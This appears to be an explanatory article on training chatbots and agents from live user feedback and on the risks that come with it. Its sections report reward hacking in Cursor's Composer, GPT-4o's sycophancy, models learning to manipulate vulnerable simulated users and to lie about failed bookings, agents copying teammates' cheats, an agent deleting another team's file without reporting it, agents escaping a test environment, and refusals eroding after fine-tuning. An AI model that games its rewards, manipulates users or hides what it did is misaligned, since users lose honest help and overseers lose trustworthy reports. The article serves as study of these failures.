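The method adapted to individual preferences much faster, at least with simulated users. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, a judge preferred the trained 4B model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste was reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But the same 8B model played both the user and the judge, and as judge it was told to consider style and ignore factual accuracy. The test shows that the model can pick up a clearly expressed taste quickly, but real users are less consistent.

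### Combining scores and hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) uses both scores and written corrections to train OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. After each turn, a judge model reads the assistant's response and the user message or tool output that follows, then scores the response +1, −1 or 0. The score serves as the advantage, with no baseline. If the next message contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The assistant then trains on both the score and the predictions it makes when shown the hint.

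The judge is instructed to count any request for a change as a failure. This rule catches polite complaints, but it also penalises a good draft when the user thinks of something new to add.

Some hints would pull the model towards text it would rarely write, which makes training unstable. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the software picks the one that least changes which tokens are most probable. The software also limits the logarithm of each probability ratio to between −1 and 1, so the comma's −2.3 in the earlier example would become −1.

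Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users working with school arithmetic problems. A student wanted answers without the formatting typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before a 4B model's first response met a user's preference three times in a row. The model either served all three users or trained separately for each.

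| Method | One model for all users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, training the weights was no faster than storing notes in memory. Training had an advantage only when users shared a model, and these users did not have conflicting preferences for the same task. Their preferences were also easy to satisfy. For example, the teaching assistant considered a comment detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long.

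A model learns slowly from hints alone because many messages contain no correction, but hints add detail when scores are also available. The quality of the hints also matters. A 32B model needed 12.5 sessions with selected hints, 15.8 with scores alone and 16.1 with random hints, so unselected hints did not help. The *OpenClaw-RL* project page had earlier reported a different ranking, in which hints alone reached a score of 0.72 after 16 updates and votes alone reached 0.23. Combining the two did best in both experiments, with a score of 0.81 in the earlier one.

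### Hesitation and leaked hints

Self-distillation has so far worked best on short tasks. In his AI Engineer talk, Ronak Malde said that his company, Trajectory, had tried it on models with 120 billion to a trillion parameters. Training became unstable at around 120 billion parameters on rollouts with 50 to 100 tool calls. Test accuracy fluctuated, and the models made more tool-call errors and began to lose formatting behaviour they had learned earlier.

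Malde calls one failure the "but wait" problem. In a long rollout, the model can move far from the approach it would take with the hint. When the version with the hint scores that rollout, it favours words that would change course, such as "wait", "maybe" and "but", at each position. Training makes these words more likely throughout the rollout, until the model keeps reconsidering and makes little progress.

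The other failure is *hint leakage*, in which the model learns to act as if it had information that was only in the hint. In Malde's example, the task is to find the last three digits of an expression, and the hint includes the answer, 000. The model then learns to start from 000 and write reasoning that leads to it.

Leakage can also teach an agent to skip investigating. Suppose users report that they can't log in, half because their login token has expired and half because they entered the wrong password. If the hint gives the cause, the model with the hint goes straight to the right repair. Without the hint, the two cases look identical, so training the model to match the hinted model's predictions teaches it to guess. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls this matching "structurally ill-posed" and shows that it can cause leakage and make long training runs unstable. *PBSD* (2026) raises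 the same concern about search agents.

Users' replies can also leak information that the model may have had no way of knowing, such as the date in "My flight is on Tuesday, not Monday". *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) borrows a test from robotics, in which extra information is safe if the model could work it out from what it can observe once deployed, and harmful if the model would have to memorise it. "You should have checked the calendar" passes this test, but the date of the flight does not.

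Malde described three ways to reduce these problems:

- Trajectory can have another model rewrite the hint. For a login failure, "the token has expired" becomes an instruction to look at the logs.
- It can measure how far the predictions with and without the hint diverge at each step, and weight the steps accordingly. If a rollout goes wrong early, training concentrates on the first step. If it goes wrong and later recovers, the steps in between count for less.
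- It can also calculate predictions with only half of the hint and combine them with those from the full hint, which makes the pull towards the hint weaker.

Malde said that on tasks that often need more than 100 tool calls, a 120-billion-parameter model with these changes did better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. He gave no scores, and his company sells this kind of training. Some independent evidence supports using less revealing hints. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites comparisons in which models improved without seeing a solution to the problem they were solving, and others in which structured guidance worked better than full solutions.

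*Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026) recommends using hints more cautiously. Training agents to match predictions made with a hint failed on the long tool-use tasks it studied. It instead uses those predictions only to decide how much credit each part of a rollout gets, and uses a verified result to judge the rollout as a whole. This gives leaked information less influence, but it requires a result that a program can check, which many conversations with users don't have.

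Cursor limits the hint to one point in the rollout. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an agent that tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a list of the available tools just before the mistake, then trains the model to make the same predictions without the list. This training applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning covers the whole rollout. The list is unlikely to leak a solution, but someone has to decide which mistakes to target and what each hint should contain. Applied Compute, which also trains agents, considers these decisions harder than running the training.

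## What happens when a model is optimised against its own users?

A company wants its model to do useful work for customers, but a reward built from their behaviour only approximates this. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that is useless or harmful to users. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It also happens in simulated training. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that might split code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity measure. They consider the risk greater in live training, because every step between the customer's screen and the weight update can contain a mistake that training could exploit.

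### Two shortcuts in Composer

Cursor found two such mistakes in the loop that updated its coding agent, Composer, every few hours. One involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score.

Training can encourage an output it never graded, because discarding an example has the same effect on the update as giving it an advantage of zero, which is better than what a failure gets. Broken calls therefore become more common on tasks where the model usually fails. Suppose that on a hard task Composer makes a valid call 90% of the time, with an average advantage of −0.6, and a broken one 10% of the time. The overall average is −0.54. In the simple policy used earlier to explain the loss of variety, the broken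 call's score then rises by its probability times its gap from that average, or 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054. If valid calls instead have an average advantage of +0.6, as on an easy task, the score falls by the same amount.

These figures are invented, and the effect depends on the baseline. If the loop subtracted the reward expected from a valid call on each task, valid calls would average zero on hard tasks too, and broken calls would gain nothing. Each situation occurs only once in a live loop, so the loop can only estimate such a baseline.

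Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the example above, giving the broken call an advantage of −1 makes its score fall by 0.036 instead of rising.

The other mistake concerned edits. Part of Composer's reward came from the code it changed, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. This is harder to recognise as a hack, because Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous.

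Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, also earns zero for doing nothing, but its incentive to do nothing reverses once a suggestion is likely enough to be accepted. Composer's incentive never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in its reward, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. The company doesn't explain the quirk or give the new formula, so outsiders can't tell whether Composer now asks questions at the right moments or merely at a steady rate.

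### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

Neither of Composer's shortcuts helped a customer who wanted working code, but a chatbot can also raise its reward by giving users something they enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

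The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

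A modest change in the weight given to predicted ratings can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If ratings are added to the main reward with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.90 to 0.86. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.10 to 1.05.

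OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The model did well on fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy in hands-on testing. None of the pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the test scores and A/B results more weight than a few testers' unease, and released the model.

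The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is difficult with reinforcement learning because signs of long-term satisfaction arrive weeks after an answer. By then the policy has changed, which makes the data more stale, and many other answers may have contributed to the user's satisfaction, which makes credit assignment harder.

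*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because no one understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### How goblins spread between models

A reward can also change behaviour far from where the developers apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a strange verbal habit through several models. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it in the resulting check. They found that after the model's launch, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

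The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

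OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the case as an example of one trained trait contaminating another.

Model outputs also fed later training. According to OpenAI, rewarding examples that contained the habit made it more common in the model's rollouts, and using such rollouts for supervised fine-tuning strengthened it further. Selecting rollouts for fine-tuning acts as an implicit reward, so removing the original reward would not remove the habit from data already collected. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

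OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding agent, Codex. The post doesn't report how many of the fine-tuning examples came from earlier models, or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them. The reward came from a style scorer, not customers' ratings, so the episode shows a habit passing between model generations through training data rather than a loop driven by users.

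### Manipulation aimed at a few users

OpenAI discovered its sycophancy problem within days because nearly everyone could see it. An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), examined what happens when only a small group of users rewards bad behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the current model talked with the simulated users, who gave positive or negative ratings, and the researchers then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not pairs of answers to compare.

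The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | No mention of an error that the user could not see | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
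| Advice on a risky step | The user took the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had received safety training and rarely behaved this way. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

At first, every simulated user was open to manipulation. This is unrealistic for therapy-style talk, so the researchers then made only some users vulnerable. The vulnerable users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others appropriate advice. It did so even when no description said that a user was gullible.

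Training on average reward favours manipulating only vulnerable users if the model can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and manipulation raises the chance of a good rating by 30 percentage points among them but lowers it by 30 among everyone else. Manipulating all users would lower the average by 28.8 points, whereas manipulating only the vulnerable ones would raise it by 0.6. In an A/B test, this targeted manipulation would look like a slight improvement.

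Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, probably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. At that rate, a reviewer reading 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into every round, but even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It also improved benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence. They then tested having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some situations, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began steering users away from booking, because removing the obvious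 cases left the subtler ones as the best way to earn a good rating.

Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering almost never stopped the harmful behaviour either. The model usually justified its advice as good for the user's wellbeing, sometimes by misreading the situation.

The researchers tried training episodes of up to ten turns, which could give a model more time to manipulate a user. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with episodes of one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The serious effects in their experiments came from short conversations and repeated retraining.

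These results depend on simulated users that the researchers set up to reward harmful answers. The experiments show what training does when such users exist and the model can recognise them, but don't measure how many real people behave that way. Williams and colleagues themselves call the risky-advice task unrealistic.

### Tests with real people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test with real people, *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries whose opinions of AI answers they had collected two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard 8B Llama model, one received a description of the person in its prompt, and two were trained on preference data, one using data pooled across participants and the other adapted to each individual.

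People preferred both trained models, which were also more sycophantic, wrote longer answers and did more to build a relationship with the user. Real people therefore reward such traits in a short test, as Meta's users did when they sent more hearts to a chatbot that had become more cheerful and less helpful. Adapting the model to each person added little over training on everyone's pooled preferences, so a company can't avoid the problem just by not personalising its model.

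Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in much the same order as the real ones, but they were far worse at predicting an individual's judgements than that person's earlier answers would suggest. This makes the general drift towards flattery in simulated experiments more believable than the details of targeting, which depend on how particular people react. No one has yet repeated the 2% experiment on real users, and doing so would expose vulnerable people to manipulation.

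Training on a user's feedback can make a model less safe even when the user praises only safe responses. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes a 14B Qwen3 model trained by self-distillation from a user's replies. The model first refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. A simulated user praised these responses, and the model was trained repeatedly on the praise. Its compliance rate on a separate set of 440 unsafe questions rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

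The feedback contained no requests for harmful answers, so this is not reward hacking in the usual sense. Replacing the user's replies with the word "Excellent" had a larger effect, raising compliance to 97% in one version of the method. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem, but harmless prompts that the researchers selected to cause it did. An ordinary product log is therefore less dangerous than the 20 harmful requests, but filtering the log for harmful content would not make it safe.

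### From one cheat to others

A reward hack is harder to tolerate when it changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful habits consistently carried over to related situations, and often to quite different ones. In a more recent Anthropic study (August 2026), models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

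Training on a narrow fault can produce broad misbehaviour, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction, and does it less when the instruction is absent. Researchers at Anthropic cite other groups' results from 2025 in which the technique prevented emergent misalignment and, when used during reinforcement learning, reduced reward hacking. But they found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, which is a drawback for a model that is trained continuously. It may also be hard to tell in advance which instructions will work.

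Cheating can spread between agents without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read one another's submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

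Rejecting a teammate's cheat offered little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In products where agents share notes or memory files, removing a bad example from the training data does not help if other agents can still read it.

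### How often current agents cheat

The broadest current comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

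The table gives the average share of runs in which each agent cheated. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA's reporting.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
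| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

The range is so wide that frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. Two models from the same company differ by a factor of nearly eight. But a low average can hide frequent cheating in a few scenarios. An agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 also averages 0.8%. A good score on set tasks also doesn't rule out misbehaviour elsewhere. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

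The rates do not show whether learning from live users makes cheating more or less likely. Grok 4.5 trained partly on Cursor's data, but the high rate for Grok 4.7 could have many other causes. To measure the effect, a company would have to test the same model before and after it learns from live users.

Gray Swan measures sycophancy separately. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that test and 30.7% on one for dark patterns, which steer users against their own interests. An agent's record on cheating therefore doesn't measure how it treats its user.

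Any such figure also depends on recognising cheating. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used a language model to search its own test records for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model may miss cases.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that a live loop gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object when it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

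The argument has some force for coding. A programmer whose agent returns a broken tool call instead of a repair will notice at once, and has a direct stake in the result that a simulated grader lacks. But the conclusion follows only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of Composer's hacks it did not. Users' objections to broken calls couldn't affect training, because Cursor was discarding those examples. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring revealed the decline in edits, but they don't say how the company discovered the broken calls.

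Users also have to see the failure. In the booking experiment, they could not see the error message, so a false confirmation earned an immediate good rating. Real customers would find out at the airport, after the model had trained on the rating. A coding agent that weakens a test so its own code passes creates the same problem because the user sees only that the tests pass.

Public complaints give a rough idea of what people notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports, and no one has verified the incidents. Of these reports, 43.4% concern agents that did more than they should have and 17.2% concern destructive actions, but only 1.2% concern tampering with tests. Test tampering may be rare, or users may notice it less often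 than obvious damage such as a deleted folder.

The claim is weakest for behaviour that people enjoy. GPT-4o's users rated the flattering version well in the A/B test, and *PRISM-X*'s participants preferred the more sycophantic models. After the full release, users helped expose the GPT-4o problem through complaints that people at OpenAI read and interpreted, but the thumbs-up reward had encouraged the flattery. A company that relies on its customers to catch such problems therefore needs to read what they say as well as count their reactions, and to have some measure of quality that doesn't depend on their approval.

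Paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal their mood, beliefs and weaknesses, and the same user then rates the answer.

### The comparison with recommendation feeds

Social media companies have run loops of this kind for years. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert observes that algorithmic feeds are AI systems that already learn by trial and error with each user. TikTok can identify a person's interests within minutes. He expects a language model that learned this way to be riskier, because it would combine a much stronger optimiser with private conversations. Given companies' present incentives, he would rather they did not offer such a model to the public at all.

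A feed chooses among videos that other people made, but a chatbot can write whatever would please a particular reader. Lambert worries mainly about a fast loop that adapts to each person. The 2% experiment suggests that a slower loop with one shared model carries some of the same risk, because the model can adjust its behaviour to cues in a conversation without storing anything about the user.

Lambert suggests keeping past conversations in memory, so that a chatbot can avoid repeating mistakes without changing its weights, or waiting until models can learn on people's own devices. Both would keep users' reactions out of a company's shared training loop. But OpenAI saw cases in which memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened in general, and a model that learns on a person's device can still learn to flatter that person.

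## Do repeated updates erode old skills, safety training or values?

An update can damage a model even when its reward is sound. A model's skills all depend on the same weights. A training step on coding tasks changes those weights to improve coding, and nothing in the REINFORCE formula protects the model's medical knowledge or its habit of refusing dangerous requests. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on new data. Losses that a company could accept from one update might add up over the many updates of a deployment loop.

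### Measuring what a model has lost

Researchers measure forgetting by testing abilities that the training did not target. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) defines the *gain* as the rise in accuracy on the new task and the *drop* as the average fall on other tasks. Suppose a model improves from 40% to 60% at arithmetic, while its score on a knowledge test falls from 70% to 64% and its safety score falls from 90% to 80%. Its gain is 20 points and its drop is 8 points. The average doesn't show that safety fell more than knowledge, and it leaves out any ability that wasn't tested.

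Longer training usually increases both the gain on the new task and the drop on old ones, so comparing two methods at one setting can be misleading. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and trained a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, factual knowledge and programming. The GRPO models learned the new task with almost no loss on these benchmarks. The fine-tuned models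 lost more of their old abilities as they got better at the new task, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses.

They propose that a model forgets more the further its predictions on the new task move from the starting model's, a distance they measured using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To test this with little compute, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method had trained it. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

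An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep a network close to its starting point. Suppose the task is to label an image of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. The network initially gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" a probability of 20%, and the odd digits the remaining 20%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the others in proportion, "4" gets 75% and "8" gets 25%, a divergence of 0.22 from the starting probabilities. A supervised dataset that labels every even digit "8" is equally correct, but matching it requires a divergence of 1.61.

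Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest change to a model that makes all its answers correct keeps the correct answers in their original proportions to one another. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training finds this smallest change. Real updates match this result only roughly. They favour whichever correct answer is already more common, as the earlier example of algebra and geometry showed.

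If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original predictions, supervised fine-tuning on the right data should also cause little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this by finding the set of correct digit labels closest to the network's own predictions and fine-tuning on them. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

They also tested whether learning from failures explained why GRPO caused less forgetting. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the current model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The protection therefore came from on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current model.

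Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 8B. Removing GRPO's penalty for diverging from the starting model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also tested how fresh the data must be, which matters for a company that retrains in batches. Fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. Having the current model generate new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed much of that forgetting. A deployment loop that trains briefly on each version's own outputs is close to generating new answers each pass, whereas one that trains for a long time on a year of old logs is closer to fine-tuning on the starting model's answers.

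Another part of the explanation may be that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear model and shows that supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct, because the model also learns the demonstrations' style, which can shift its boundary between right and wrong answers. Users do respond to style, as Meta's experiment with heart emojis showed, so a loop that trains on their reactions may lose some of the protection that a correctness-only reward provides.

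### Less forgetting is not none

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy. Some used datasets released years before the model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining. They trained a 4B Qwen model that reads images and text on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the model's average accuracy on each task right after training on that task and after training on all five. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' method.

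| Method | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly causes forgetting here, but GRPO lost only half as much as supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The results contradict the stronger idea that on-policy training makes forgetting negligible over a series of different tasks.

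Luo and colleagues also dispute where to measure distance. GRPO's penalty compares the new and old policies on the new task's prompts, but forgetting happens on the old task's prompts. The two measurements agree only if the tasks are similar. They prove a bound that uses the old prompts:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here, $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token. For a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the bound still allows a loss of 22 percentage points when the average divergence is only 0.0001. The bound identifies divergence as the quantity to control, but it is too loose to guarantee much about long answers.

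The shift in a model's outputs, measured by KL divergence, may not fully explain forgetting either. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a 3B Qwen model that learned to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, though learning was slower. KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting.

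*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fall as a fine-tuned model moves away from its starting point, but that they fall less in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their rule holds for frontier models, and they did not study online training on off-policy data, which is common in live products.

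Models also retain some sequences of lessons more easily than others. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8B Qwen model by self-distillation on 1,500 simulated interactions, introducing a new user preference every 500. The model learned the later preferences and kept the earlier ones, but the three were compatible, so it could satisfy them all at once.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

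Safety training is easier to damage than most skills. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that answered almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models then gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

Guo and colleagues found that random examples, and those that conflicted least with safety, did about as much damage to it as those that conflicted most. A few unusual examples therefore don't fully explain the damage, and a company can't solve the problem by screening its logs for suspicious sessions. The selection of examples can still make things worse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which harmless examples that resembled harmful data weakened safety.

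The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues examined one model's internal signals and found that a tendency to refuse still built up through its layers, but a stronger tendency to comply now overrode it near the output. Such damage is easy to cause, but also fairly easy to repair if someone notices it. Starting the answer with a standard refusal phrase could halve the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals.

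These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the problem. Across several models and five sets of unsafe prompts, the average rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning. But the two groups of models were trained on different data, and some of the models that received reinforcement learning had little safety training to lose. One of them gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest prompt set before reinforcement learning began.

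The fairest comparison is among models that started from the same 32B Qwen model. On the largest prompt set, the original gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the rate to 15.7%, a smaller increase than in two models fine-tuned on written reasoning, which had rates of 27.5% and 50.3%.

Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays constant if success at the task is statistically independent of safety. Independence is plausible for mathematics, where a correct answer is neither safe nor unsafe. It is much less plausible for users' reactions, because people who make a harmful request are more likely to reward an answer than a refusal.

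In their formula, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the reward for complying is 0.2 higher than for refusing. The odds of compliance are then multiplied by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises the compliance rate from 5% to 74%, whereas equal rewards would leave it at 5%.

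On-policy data do not guarantee safety either. In the self-distillation experiment described earlier, praising a model's own safe answers made it less safe.

### What it costs to preserve behaviour

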